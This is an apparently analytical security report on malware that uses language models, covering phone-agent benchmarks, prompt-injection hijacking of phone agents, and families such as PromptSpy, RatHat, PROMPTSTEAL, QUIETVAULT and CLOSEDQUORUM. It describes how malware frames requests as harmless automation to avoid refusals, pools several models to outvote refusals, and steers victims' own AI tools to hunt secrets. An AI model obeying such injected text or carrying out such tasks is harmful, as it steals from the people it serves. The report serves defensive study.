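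These scores are lower than those on the leaderboard partly because the rules were stricter. Every agent had to stay within AndroidWorld's official limit, about ten steps for a simple task, while some normally plan for up to 120. Ying and colleagues also gave no credit for changing an app's database directly through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool for controlling a phone from a computer. An implant that relies on accessibility access could not make such changes either, so the stricter test is closer to its situation. But malware has no step limit and could keep trying for longer.

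Coati took an average of 172 seconds and 154,000 tokens per task. AndroidWorld tasks take about 13 steps, so each step took roughly 13 seconds and 12,000 tokens. The earlier examples in this report assumed three seconds and 6,000 tokens per step, which looks optimistic, at least for an agent that checks its work as carefully as Coati does. In another test, Coati passed easy steps to a faster model, which cut the median time for seven everyday tasks from 64 seconds to 39.

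Checking the result helps less than the simple retry calculation suggests. Of the tasks Coati reported as complete, 8.0% had failed when it ran without its checking system and 5.4% when it ran with it. But Coati completed no more tasks with the checks than in the one trial without them, when it scored 89.7%. Some mistakes were invisible on the screen, such as a brightness slider that looked full when the setting was just short of the maximum.

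Newer benchmarks are harder. *Trace2World* (2026) lists results for MobileWorld, where 73 of the 117 tasks involve more than one app. Kimi-K3 scored 74.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 70.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 67.5%. Qwen-UI-Agent, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 82.1%, so a criminal would not necessarily need a commercial API to get a model that operates phones well. A model of this size is too big to hide in a phone app, but an attacker could run it on a C2 server, where no model provider could cut it off.

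### From benchmark scores to attacks

*HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports a score of 82.6% on the AndroidWorld benchmark but only 42.0% on a set of tasks carried out on physical phones with Chinese apps. The tasks were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the phones. But the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives several reasons to expect a gap. Apps change over time, pop-ups cover the screen, networks fail, and permission requests and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) interrupt the task. Still, Coati completed all 27 runs of a nine-task test on one Android phone, although the researchers designed the tasks themselves.

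Most benchmark tasks start from a clean screen. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents continue after a mistake. The researchers restored a phone to its state just after an earlier agent's first error and asked various agents to finish the task. FinalRun completed 66% of the test tasks from a clean start but 44% after an error. MobileRun, which used the same Gemini model, went from 79% to 68%. Success from a clean start only partly predicted how well an agent recovered.

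A legitimate assistant can also ask its user for help. Qwen-UI-Agent can hand control to the user when it reaches a CAPTCHA and ask for confirmation before a payment. Coati leaves permission requests to the user. An implant would have to get past these obstacles alone or trick the victim into helping, which might reveal the attack. The victim may also pick up the phone in the middle of a task. Coati takes nearly three minutes per task on average, which is acceptable for an assistant but a long time for malware to control a phone unnoticed.

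The services that criminals target try to stop them, unlike the calendar app in a benchmark. Suppose a bank's fraud checks block nine out of ten fraudulent transfers that reach them. An agent that completes 86.5% of its tasks would get 8.65% of its transfers through, and a perfect agent would get 10% through. The fraud checks, which the benchmark doesn't measure, would stop far more transfers than the agent's errors would. Benchmarks of ordinary tasks also don't show how often a model would refuse a clearly criminal request.

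However, some attacks are easier than the benchmark tasks. PromptSpy's single task for Gemini may take just a few gestures, so its developers don't need a model that can find a meeting in a calendar or create a playlist. Attackers can also choose their victims and ignore phones where the malware fails. A score of 86.5% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate of attacks, depending on what the attacker wants to do.

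### Hijacking the victim's own agent

If the victim already has an AI agent that operates the phone, an attacker can try to take control of that agent instead of supplying a model. The agent already has the access it needs to press buttons, and its requests to the model come from the victim's legitimate account, so the attacker needs no API key and pays no model fees.

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks on five open-source phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five run on a computer, take screenshots of the phone and control it through ADB. The researchers assumed that the victim had installed a malicious app. The app could not modify Android or the agent, but some of the attacks needed a permission that the user had to grant.

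The team developed seven attacks. Some changed what the agent saw on the screen, while others interfered with the data passing between the phone and the computer. Each of the five agents was vulnerable to at least six. The researchers ran each attack 20 times per agent, and the attacks that applied to an agent nearly always succeeded. All five agents entered login details into a fake WeChat screen in every trial. In a separate demonstration, the researchers combined several attacks on AppAgent so that an app on the phone could run a command on the computer controlling it.

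However, in the tests with text that a person would be unlikely to notice, an attack counted as successful if the model read the text, even if it did not obey it. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read such text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of visibility tested. Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not study how to write persuasive instructions. The fake login screen and the AppAgent demonstration are stronger evidence that an attacker can control an agent, because the agents acted on what they saw.

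Other researchers have studied similar attacks, some of which need no malicious app because they use content from other people that apps legitimately show. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), earlier work established that attackers can hijack phone agents through on-screen content, and that the consequences can be severe. But people have had to find a suitable place in each app and write the attack text by hand, much as they write routines for scripted malware.

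Few phone owners are likely to use the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, because using them requires a separate computer and a developer setting on the phone. The five projects had more than 37,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2026, which suggests a lot of interest from developers. The study did not cover assistants that come with the phone, such as Samsung's Bixby. Some weaknesses affected only certain agents. AppAgent and AppAgentX, for example, were immune to one way of intercepting typed text because they send it by a different route. More people could be at risk if agents that people install as ordinary apps, like Coati, become popular.

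### Feasibility and demand

A failed prototype does not show that an attack is impossible, because its designers may have used a weak model or made poor use of a good one. In Lim and colleagues' tests, Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered from 27.5% of errors on its own, but from 67.5% when it ran inside MobileRun, which added steps for checking and replanning. A low score like the Dolphin model's 10.9% could therefore soon be out of date, even without a new model.

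How prototypes fail may be more useful to defenders than their success rates. You et al.'s controller could easily detect when the model repeated a failed command. An implant might also repeat failed commands on a victim's computer, but the researchers did not test whether security software would detect this.

Laboratory tests can't measure how common these attacks are, because the researchers choose every target. Finding a malware sample, as in the case of PromptLock, doesn't establish how common they are either.

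Experiments also cannot establish whether criminals want such tools. Raz and colleagues predict that a model will make it profitable to extort small victims who are not worth a skilled operator's time. Their cost figures make this plausible, but the figures mainly compare the model with the staff and infrastructure of a traditional ransomware operation. A criminal would also compare it with buying or renting ordinary ransomware, which already works and does not depend on a model that might refuse instructions.

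## Phone malware found using model APIs

In 2026, security companies described four families of Android malware that use or download a language model. PromptSpy and RatHat use a model to determine where to press on the victim's screen, so a model at least partly directs both. ArcticRAT uses a model to read stolen text messages. SurxRAT downloads a model, but the reasons are less clear. Analysts have samples of all four, but the evidence of use against real victims is strongest for RatHat.

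### PromptSpy

On 13 January 2026, someone in Hong Kong uploaded three samples of an unfamiliar Android program to VirusTotal. The program gave an attacker remote control of a phone through VNC, a system for viewing and operating a screen over a network. Four samples of a more advanced version followed from Argentina on 10 February. ESET named the first version VNCSpy and the second PromptSpy, because the second sends prompts to Google's Gemini model.

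ESET considers PromptSpy the first Android malware to use generative AI (models that produce text or images) while running. Earlier phone malware used simpler machine learning. For example, Android.Phantom, which the security company Dr.Web discovered, recognises advertisements in screenshots and clicks on them to defraud advertisers.

PromptSpy's installation involves no AI. The victim downloads an app called MorganArg, whose icon resembles Chase bank's, and the app displays a notice about an update. The update is PromptSpy, which the victim has to install by hand and then give accessibility access.

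PromptSpy uses Gemini only to lock itself in the phone's list of recent apps, so that neither the user nor Android closes it. ESET believes the malware does this before the operator connects, so that nothing interrupts the remote session.

The malware covers the screen with a loading message and opens the list of recent apps. It copies the interface tree into XML, a text format that labels each item, and sends it to Gemini with the goal and the phone's model name. Gemini's answer has a fixed structure, so ordinary code can read it. One field gives the status of the task (in progress, completed or impossible), another gives a reason, and others specify a gesture and its coordinates. The malware performs the gesture and sends the new tree, repeating until Gemini's answer indicates that the app is locked.

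In one exchange that ESET published, Gemini found MorganArg in the list and chose a long press on it, 586 pixels from the left edge and 1,126 from the top. Its response explained that this would open a menu, which should include an option to lock the app. Gemini had not yet received the contents of that menu, so its next decision would depend on what the long press opened. On a phone that uses a different gesture, the new tree would contain no lock option and Gemini could try something else.

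Gemini can choose only from gestures that PromptSpy's developers programmed, such as a tap, a long press or a swipe. The malware sends it the tree without a screenshot. A locked app may show just a small padlock, and if the manufacturer gave that icon no text description, the tree could look the same before and after locking. Gemini would then have no evidence that the app was locked. ESET captured traffic confirming that the malware and Gemini exchange these messages. But it published no success rates for different phones, and its claim that the method works on nearly any device is still untested.

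The rest of PromptSpy is conventional. It can steal the lock-screen PIN or password, film the victim drawing an unlock pattern, list the installed apps and record the screen. To prevent its removal, it places transparent rectangles over certain buttons so that the victim's taps do nothing. It finds those buttons by looking for words such as "stop", "clear" and "Uninstall", the same brittle method TrickMo uses. The victim can still remove it by restarting the phone in safe mode, which disables apps that did not come with the phone.

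ESET had not detected PromptSpy on any customer's phone and said it might be only a proof of concept. But somebody had prepared for a real campaign, with a download site, a fake bank page in Spanish, and a second malicious app with the same name and icon that offered victims an "update". The second app also carried the same developer certificate, a digital signature that identifies who built an app. The distribution servers were all offline by the time ESET looked.

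The absence of detections is weak evidence that there were no victims. If ESET's software ran on 1% of phones in Argentina and the malware infected 100 phones there at random, the chance that none of them had ESET's software would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The uploads from Argentina also don't show whether there were victims, because they could have come from a victim, a researcher or the developers.

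In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a second analysis of PromptSpy, which found that the malware's Gemini code is a self-contained module called GeminiAutomationAgent. The module's general instructions present the work as harmless automation, which makes such requests hard for a model to refuse, and a separate routine adds the goal. The group also found that operators can restart the malware on an inactive phone through Firebase Cloud Messaging, Google's service for sending notifications to apps. Google has since disabled the assets associated with PromptSpy.

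The module sends its requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. The malware reaches this hosted model over the internet and needs an API key, although Computer Weekly describes it as the "onboard" Gemini service. The attackers can replace the key, but ESET found that the model is hardcoded, so PromptSpy's requests will presumably fail once Google retires that model.

### RatHat

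RatHat is a more complete criminal tool. *Threat Intelligence*, the mobile security company Zimperium's list of its own research, describes it as an AI-powered remote access trojan that steals banking PINs and one-time codes and can reinstall itself. *New 'RatHat' Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* (Poireault, 2026) describes the analysis that Zimperium published on 16 September.

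The attackers use text messages, malicious advertisements and forum posts to lead people to fake download pages. Some of these pages offer a popular streaming app or the Chrome browser, according to *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026). Once installed, the app asks for accessibility access, either to fix a supposed network restriction or in return for promised money.

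RatHat then turns on a wireless debugging feature meant for developers and connects the phone to itself through ADB, which gives it more control than an ordinary app can have. Two other programs run outside the app. One carries out system commands, such as removing security apps or stopping Android from suspending RatHat to save power. The other keeps a connection open to the attacker's server so the attacker can send any ADB command, including ones RatHat has no built-in feature for.

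RatHat's methods of stealing are conventional too. It puts fake login screens over banking apps and intercepts text messages. It also records where the victim touches the screen and uses a database of keypad layouts to match those positions to keys. This lets it work out a PIN without using a model or reading anything on the screen.

RatHat uses the model to find things on the screen. It sends the model the interface tree as XML, with instructions in Mandarin. According to Poireault, the model can reply with the coordinates of the centre of a named target, the target's text as it appears on the screen, or an instruction to scroll.

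Suppose the malware needs to press "Allow" on a phone set to Spanish. Its prompt names the target in Mandarin, and the model matches it by meaning to the button labelled "Permitir" and returns the coordinates of the button's centre. If the malware requests the button's text instead, the model has to return "Permitir" untranslated so that ordinary code can search the tree for that exact word. If the button is further down the page, the model returns a command to scroll, and the malware can then send the next screen.

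In this arrangement, RatHat's code already specifies what to look for. PromptSpy gives Gemini a goal and lets it work out the steps, so RatHat, as Poireault describes it, delegates less in each request. But Zimperium refers to "real-time GenAI decision loops", and Arntz mentions a form of semi-autonomous control over the phone. Those phrases could describe a model that plans a route through several menus, or one that finds each button in a sequence the developers wrote. The three kinds of answer fit the second interpretation better.

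Even so, a developer who uses a model to find buttons can write a single list of targets that works across languages and manufacturers. But if a phone needs an extra step that isn't on the list, the malware could get stuck, whereas PromptSpy's model could look for another way.

### Who runs RatHat, and on which model

Zimperium did not name the model, calling it "one of the world's most popular generative AI assistants", but Poireault noticed that a diagram in the analysis pointed to Gemini. The Hacker News' *RatHat Android Malware Console Uses Gemini to Identify Higher-Value Victims* (2026) reports that the attackers' control panel uses Gemini, though for a different job. The developers could easily have used the same provider for both, so Gemini is the most likely candidate for the phone as well.

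The evidence about the attackers' location is weaker. Poireault reports that they appear to operate in China, and that the main indication is the Mandarin in the prompts. Whoever wrote the prompts may live elsewhere, as many Mandarin speakers do, and the people using the malware may not be the people who wrote it. Cleafy's *From BlackCat to Panda Workshop*, published in late September 2026, categorises RatHat as malware-as-a-service, meaning that developers supply it to other criminals for a fee.

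ESET was more cautious about similar evidence in PromptSpy, whose code contains developers' notes in simplified Chinese. ESET concluded with medium confidence that PromptSpy came from a Chinese-speaking environment and made no claim about where its operators were.

Cleafy's research concerns the control panel, the website criminals use to manage infected phones. RatHat's Android app hardly changed between late 2025 and September 2026. During that time, the panel went through three generations in six months and changed its name from BlackCat to Panda Workshop. The panel now builds, signs and publishes new copies of the malware, and rebuilds them on a schedule so that the files no longer match ones antivirus companies have catalogued. The developers evidently thought their time was better spent making RatHat easier to run than giving it more autonomy on the phone.

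The panel also shows that an operator clicks once to install the program that runs system commands. RatHat's software on the phone then carries out the remaining steps automatically, but a person can still decide which phones go through this stage.

The panel uses Gemini to rank victims by how valuable they look. Check Point Research had predicted that AI would be more useful to attackers once they used it to choose victims, and that use could save them a lot of time. If a panel controlled 1,000 phones and an operator needed five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 83 hours. Checking only the 50 that the model ranked highest would take just over four hours. A simple rule that put phones with several banking apps first might save much of the same time, but it could not tell from a victim's messages that one of the accounts was nearly empty.

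This ranking happens in the panel, so it alone would not make RatHat model-directed. It might still be more useful to the attackers than help with pressing buttons.

According to The Hacker News, Cleafy traced nearly 100 deployments of the panel since April 2026. The number of victims could be much higher or much lower, because a single panel can manage many phones and some panels may have been tests or replacements for ones that had shut down. But criminals have little reason to keep setting up panels if they have no phones to control, so the case for real use is much stronger than it is for PromptSpy.

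### ArcticRAT

ArcticRAT began as a program for stealing cryptocurrency from selected targets and became a general remote access trojan, according to Zimperium. It can display fake lock screens, misuse ADB and let an attacker operate the phone without the victim seeing. It also uses xAI's Grok model to search stolen text messages for one-time codes and account balances.

*ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) also distinguishes the attackers' role, controlling the phone, from Grok's, identifying security codes in the messages. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Uses Grok AI to Analyse Stolen Banking Texts* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that the malware can inspect the victim's installed apps, which would let an attacker see which banks the victim uses.

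Messages are hard to sort with simple rules. Suppose a bank sends an alert that a purchase of 1,250.00 has gone through, the available balance is 8,430.15 and the reference number is 449201. A script that looks for any six-digit number would mistake the reference number for a one-time code. A script that takes the largest amount as the balance would be right here, but wrong if the purchase were larger than the money left in the account. A developer can write better rules for each bank and language, but a model can usually interpret a new format without them.

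Mistakes and delays are less of a problem in this task than in operating a phone. If Grok misses a code, the attacker still has the original message and can read it. Each message is also separate, so an error in one does not affect the others. One-time codes often expire within minutes, but waiting a few seconds for the model's answer would rarely matter.

Analysing stolen data is a fifth role for a model, in addition to writing malware, generating code on the device, relaying orders and choosing the next action. RatHat's victim ranking is another example of this role. According to the published descriptions, Grok does not choose what ArcticRAT does on the phone, so ArcticRAT is not model-directed malware. It may still show what criminals find useful, because reading thousands of stolen messages is tedious and a cheap model can do it well.

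### SurxRAT

*SURXRAT* (2026), by the security company Cyble, describes SurxRAT, a trojan that its developers sell through Telegram. Resellers and partners buy different kinds of licence and create their own versions, while the developers keep control of the central servers. SurxRAT's code comes from an older malware family called Arsink. Cyble found that newer samples also download a large language model module, and interpreted this as a sign that the developers were expanding what the malware could do.

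Khushal's forum post about the research, *Cyble uncovers SURXRAT's evolution across versions, built on ArsinkRAT code*, gives the size of the download as more than 23 gigabytes. The malware fetches it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, only under certain conditions. The download appears to be linked to slowing down the phone or its network connection.

On a connection of 50 megabits per second, a file of that size would take about an hour to arrive:

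23 × 8 × 1,000 / 50 = 3,680 seconds ≈ 61 minutes

Running the model would be even harder. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so a 23-gigabyte file could hold about 11.5 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as the largest model Hortea and colleagues tested. They already considered that model too demanding for widespread use in malware. The file is also bigger than the working memory of most phones. It would be a very poor choice for pressing buttons, but almost any large file would work if the malware's developers wanted to clog the victim's connection.

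In a short summary of the SurxRAT research, Zimperium makes the much stronger claims that the malware can generate realistic phishing content and interact autonomously with apps to steal passwords. A download does not establish either ability. Zimperium writes in another summary that PromptSpy uses AI to compose convincing phishing messages, but the only use of Gemini that ESET found was to lock the app in the list of recent apps.

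These errors matter because Zimperium is also the main source for RatHat and ArcticRAT. Its work on those two is better evidence, since its researchers analysed the malware themselves. For RatHat, they identified specific answers the model returns, and Cleafy studied the same family separately. What we know about ArcticRAT depends more heavily on Zimperium.

### The four families compared

| Family | Model | Decisions delegated to the model | Human role | Evidence of victims |
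|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSpy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Which gestures will lock the app in the recent-apps list | Controlling the phone through VNC | None confirmed, but there were signs of a planned campaign in Argentina |
| RatHat | Probably Gemini on the phone; Gemini in the control panel | Where a named target is and whether to scroll; which victims look most valuable | Running the panel, starting the system-command program and sending further commands | Nearly 100 control panels since April 2026, with no direct count of victims |
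| ArcticRAT | Grok | Which parts of stolen messages are codes or balances | Controlling the phone and using the stolen data | Unclear |
| SurxRAT | A downloaded model of over 23 GB | None demonstrated | Buying, distributing and operating the malware | Unclear, although the developers sell it to criminals |

### How much the model matters

ESET and Google Threat Intelligence Group disagree about the significance of PromptSpy. ESET says that AI is a "relatively minor part" of the code and only keeps the malware running. Google Threat Intelligence Group sees PromptSpy as a sign of a shift towards attacks that run without human supervision, and believes the developers designed the AI module so that they could extend it to many other goals.

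Part of this disagreement is about whether to judge the malware by what it does now or by what it could do later. But the two analyses also seem to conflict on the facts, since ESET says that the prompt is fixed in the code, while Google's researchers say that the goal is not fixed in the initial prompt. Both can be right if the program stores the initial prompt and the goal as separate fixed texts and joins them before contacting Gemini. A developer could then create a new version by changing only the goal, but an operator could not give a new goal to a phone that is already infected. Google's researchers list several things that attackers can replace remotely, including the API key and the VNC server, but the goal is not among them.

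The separate goal is fairly weak evidence of the developers' intentions. Programmers routinely separate general instructions from a particular task, and code adapted from a legitimate phone assistant would have the same design.

PromptSpy can also replay a victim's PIN or unlock pattern. Google's researchers list this among its "AI-enabled capabilities", but nothing in their description of the feature involves Gemini, and replaying a recorded pattern doesn't require a model. If this feature isn't counted as AI-enabled, PromptSpy looks less autonomous than their report suggests.

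ESET researcher Lukáš Štefanko told Computer Weekly that AI plays only a minor role in PromptSpy but could make it much more adaptable. That description needs some qualification because the amount of code is a poor measure of importance. Suppose scripts could lock the app on six phones out of ten, and the model succeeded on half of the others. The malware would then work on eight phones out of ten, a third more than before, even if only a tiny fraction of its code involved the model.

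Comparing PromptSpy with VNCSpy, an earlier version without the AI, also helps show how much the model matters. VNCSpy already gave attackers full remote control of the phone, which they could use for theft. Adding Gemini helped attackers by making that control less likely to be interrupted.

RatHat has no such earlier version to compare, but other malware can do some of the same things. RedHook, an Android trojan that Group-IB analysed in July 2026, also gets ADB access by turning on wireless debugging and connecting the phone to itself. Group-IB attributes RedHook's extra powers to wireless debugging and to Shizuku, an existing framework for using ADB from an app. ESET's *Silent takeover* (2026) introduced TZRat on 1 December. *TZRat Android malware turns on developer mode to spy on screens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that TZRat also pairs the phone with itself, then streams the screen to the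 attacker without a consent prompt or the usual casting icon.

Neither Group-IB nor ESET presents its discovery as AI malware. If both families get through these menus with ordinary code, RatHat's most powerful technique does not require a model. A model might still help RatHat do this on more kinds of phone, but confirming that would require a comparison across devices.

Most new phone malware still seems not to use a language model. Zimperium's research page covers well over a dozen families of Android malware, but mentions a language model in its short descriptions of only two, RatHat and ArcticRAT. One of the others, Rokarolla, targets 217 banking and cryptocurrency apps by showing fake screens, stealing messages and taking complete control of the phone. The true number of families that use a model could be higher, because a short description could leave out a minor use of AI. However,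 security companies have a strong reason to mention AI when they find it.

Models could probably do more in phone malware than they do now. PromptSpy's developers chose one of Google's smallest models, while the best phone agents now complete nearly all of the tasks in AndroidWorld. Criminals who already have remote control of a phone may see little benefit in letting a model carry out the theft, when a mistake could alert the victim or the bank.

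New samples could settle much of the dispute over PromptSpy. A version in which the same module opened a banking app or changed security settings would suggest that Google's interpretation is right. Google may not need to wait for new samples, because each request PromptSpy sends to Gemini includes the goal. Any requests Google has kept would show whether the attackers ever set a different goal.

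## Computer malware found using model APIs

Phone malware has mostly used models to navigate the screen. On a computer, malware can do almost anything by running commands or code. Language models produce both easily because they are text, so most computer samples use a model to write commands or code. Samples vary widely in how much they leave the model to decide, and in two well-known cases it decides nothing.

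### Samples that use no model

SesameOp is a backdoor, a hidden way for attackers to return to a computer they have already broken into. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) reports that the company's incident response team found it in July 2025 on a network where spies had been present for several months. The backdoor received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants and storing their settings and messages.

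The attackers used this storage to exchange messages with the backdoor. The backdoor created an entry in an OpenAI account under the infected computer's name, then checked the account for new messages. A message either set how long the backdoor should wait before checking again or contained an order. The backdoor deleted each order from the account, decrypted it and carried it out. It then left the encrypted result in the account for the attackers to collect.

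OpenAI reviewed SesameOp's account and found a limited number of API calls and no use of its models. SesameOp's operators therefore avoided a risk present in RatGPT, where ChatGPT had to read each command and repeat it in an answer, and could have changed the command by mistake. They also encrypted the commands and results, so the messages in the account would have revealed little about the attack.

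OpenAI disabled the account and its API key. It had also scheduled the Assistants API for retirement in August 2026, so any copies of SesameOp with other keys would presumably have stopped working then. There is very strong evidence that spies used SesameOp, but misusing an AI company's servers is different from using AI.

The sample that Akamai found is a remote access trojan that doesn't contact any AI company. It first tries one server and, if that fails, connects to another that the attackers run on Tencent's cloud service. The second server's web address ends in the same path that OpenAI and many other providers use for chat requests, so someone skimming a log of web addresses could easily mistake it for AI traffic.

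The disguise can be detected because the malware sends only an encoded string, while a normal chat request names a model, contains a list of messages and carries an API key. Akamai examined traffic to 151 chat addresses of this kind among its customers and found that all of it resembled the usual format. A company can also block the attackers' server without interrupting any real AI service.

Nothing Akamai found indicates that a model sends the malware its instructions, though Akamai points out that the attackers could in theory have one behind the address. The malware accepts about two dozen fixed instructions, such as taking a screenshot, listing the running programs or adding an administrator account, and a person or a simple script could send all of them. Older versions from May and September 2025 accepted similar instructions from a different server. Akamai names no victims.

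### Malware that asks for code

PROMPTFLUX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group identified in June 2025, prompts a model to change the malware's appearance. It runs a decoy installer to hide its other activity, and it tries to spread by copying itself to USB drives and shared network folders. One version contains a module called "Thinking Robot", which regularly prompts Gemini for code to help it avoid antivirus software. Another version prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program.

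Each rewritten version has to keep the decoy, the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite, so Gemini changes the code's appearance but not the function its developers chose.

Hourly rewriting is also a risky way to maintain a program, because each version is based on the previous one. Suppose 99% of rewrites work and the malware doesn't test them before replacing itself. The chance that it still works after a day, and after a week, is:

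0.99^24 ≈ 0.79

0.99^168 ≈ 0.18

A broken version may be unable to ask for a repair, so one bad rewrite could end the infection.

Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the PROMPTFLUX malware was still in development and could not yet compromise a device or network. Its developers had disabled the function that updates the program, limited the number of requests to Gemini and set it to log the model's answers. The file names suggest that the developers hoped to make money from a wide range of victims. Google disabled the assets associated with the malware.

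HONESTCUE, which Google's researchers described in February 2026, prompts Gemini for C# source code that downloads and starts a second piece of malware. HONESTCUE compiles this code in the computer's memory, so antivirus software has no file to scan for that part. The developers decided in advance what the code should do and when to run it. Many legitimate programs also download and start files, so a model might not identify the request as malicious. Google's researchers thought HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group.

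MalTerminal starts by asking its operator to select a type of malware, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Sentinelone finds malterminal malware using OpenAI GPT-4*. GPT-4 then writes either ransomware or a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker and lets them run commands on the victim's computer. Such a menu makes more sense on an attacker's own computer, or in a demonstration, than on a victim's computer.

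SentinelOne estimated MalTerminal's age from the OpenAI interface it uses. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* reports that the interface closed in late 2023, and a developer would have had little reason to write malware for it after that. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so MalTerminal probably dates from the months in between, which makes it about as old as RatGPT. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal in the wild, and says it may have been a proof of concept or a tool for testing an organisation's defences.

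### PROMPTSTEAL

PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of malware using a model API in attacks on real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it against Ukraine in June 2025. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Ukraine's national computer emergency team calls the same malware LAMEHUG and linked it to a phishing campaign in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

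PROMPTSTEAL looks like a program for generating images. While the victim uses it, the malware sends requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that specialises in code. The model is open-weight, but PROMPTSTEAL uses a hosted copy through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen keys.

One of PROMPTSTEAL's requests to the model is for Windows commands that collect information about the computer, its running programs and its network. The other is for commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files from three of the user's folders into one folder. The malware runs whatever commands it receives and sends the results to the attackers' server.

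APT28 had already chosen the information, the file types and the folders, which left very few choices to the model. PROMPTSTEAL also has no decision loop and runs the commands "blindly", as Google Threat Intelligence Group puts it. If the model returned a faulty command, PROMPTSTEAL would probably just collect less data.

The model can't have saved APT28 much work, since any competent Windows administrator could write these commands. A more likely benefit is that antivirus scanners have fewer fixed commands to match, although the malware still copies the same kinds of documents into the same folder on every computer. APT28 may also have been experimenting. Later samples were harder to analyse and used a different C2 method, so APT28 evidently thought the malware worth developing further.

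None of this tells us how many documents APT28 stole, or whether PROMPTSTEAL worked better than a version with the commands written in.

### QUIETVAULT

QUIETVAULT relies more on the model. It steals tokens, which programs use like passwords, for GitHub and for npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. These tokens have recognisable formats, so ordinary code can find them. Other secrets are harder to find, such as a database password in a page of notes or an API key in the settings of an abandoned project.

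QUIETVAULT looks for AI command-line tools on the victim's computer. Developers use these tools as programming assistants, typing instructions in a text window. The malware prompts the tool to search the computer for further secrets, then uploads what it finds to a public GitHub repository, an online project folder that anyone can open.

The malware's developers set the goal and the upload method, but the AI tool has to judge what counts as a secret. Check Point Research expected this kind of judgement to make AI useful to attackers. PROMPTSTEAL, by contrast, takes every document of certain types, including worthless ones.

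QUIETVAULT is also an example of "living off the LLM" in a real attack. As with a hijacked phone agent, any requests to a provider go through the victim's own account, so suspending that account would stop the search but also cut off the victim. The method works only where such a tool is installed, but GitHub and npm tokens belong mostly to programmers, who are also the most likely to use AI programming assistants.

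Google Threat Intelligence Group lists QUIETVAULT as "observed in operations", so its use against real victims is better established than that of PROMPTFLUX or MalTerminal. The group did not report how many extra secrets the AI tools found, so we can't tell whether the model added much to the token theft.

### CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM is a Windows implant that uses a panel of commercial models, which can include DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini, to choose what it does next. Fetterman describes it as the first publicly documented Windows implant, to Talos's knowledge, to delegate command-and-control (C2) decisions this way.

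When CLOSEDQUORUM starts, it records the computer's name, its Windows version, some details of its processor and whether the malware has administrator rights. Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*, a summary of the Talos research, explains that the malware puts these facts into every request. It also includes the name of a target program, which it updates each time. The models receive this description and a menu of four actions:

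- "steal" runs three functions for stealing passwords and other data, all at once.
- "inject" hides malicious code inside another program, using one of two methods.
- "persist" sets up the implant to stay on the computer.
- "move" does nothing in the sample Talos analysed. Its name suggests that the developer planned to add a way to spread to other computers.

Each model picks an action and supplies any details the action needs. According to Capstone Technologies Group, the models don't write code, so CLOSEDQUORUM's own routines must produce the code for "inject".

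A short menu lets ordinary code use the models' answers. The code only has to check which of four words an answer contains, and the developer can write and test the code for each action in advance. With an open-ended prompt, one model might return "collecting the browser's saved logins", another several paragraphs about stealth, and a third the name of a tool that isn't on the computer. Ordinary code would struggle to interpret these answers or carry them out.

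The menu also makes voting possible. Two open-ended plans would almost never match exactly, but two votes for "steal" are easy to count.

The models can do only what the developer anticipated, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. If a victim keeps valuable files in an unusual program, a model might recognise the program's name but has no action for opening it. There are also only six orders in which to do each of the three working actions once, so fixed rules could easily replace the models.

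### A vote and its failures

Suppose CLOSEDQUORUM has just infected a computer and queries the four models for what to do. DeepSeek returns "persist", Qwen and Mistral return "steal", and Gemini refuses. "Steal" wins by two votes to one, so the malware starts stealing passwords.

Now suppose that Mistral's service is also down, leaving one vote each for "steal" and "persist". According to Decipher, DeepSeek decides ties, so this time the malware chooses "persist". The outage at one provider has changed the attack, even though the victim's computer is the same.

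The tie-breaking rule gives DeepSeek more influence than an equal vote would. If all four models answer, DeepSeek's choice wins whenever at least one other model agrees with it, because the remaining models can at best produce a tie, which DeepSeek wins. The other three can overrule DeepSeek only if none of them agrees with it and at least two of them agree with each other.

If each of the four providers has a 20% chance of giving no usable answer, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail at once is:

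0.2^4 = 0.0016

This is about one request in 600, compared with one in five for malware that relies on a single provider. If only one model answers, its vote presumably decides what the malware does. If none answers, CLOSEDQUORUM falls back on the word "consensus", which has no action attached to it. The malware then waits and tries again.

The models are unlikely to fail independently, however. A fault at one company may not affect the others, but every model receives the same request. CLOSEDQUORUM's instructions openly describe the task as planning malware, according to Capstone Technologies Group, whereas PromptSpy's prompt makes its task look like harmless automation. If one well-protected model refuses CLOSEDQUORUM's request, the others may refuse for the same reason, and repeating the request is unlikely to help.

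The malware's requests may also lack a record of its earlier actions. Capstone Technologies Group mentions none, and the details of the computer stay the same from one request to the next. If so, nothing in a request shows whether the malware has already stolen the passwords, and the models may keep choosing "steal". PromptSpy has a much better decision loop in this respect, because it sends Gemini a new description of the screen after every gesture.

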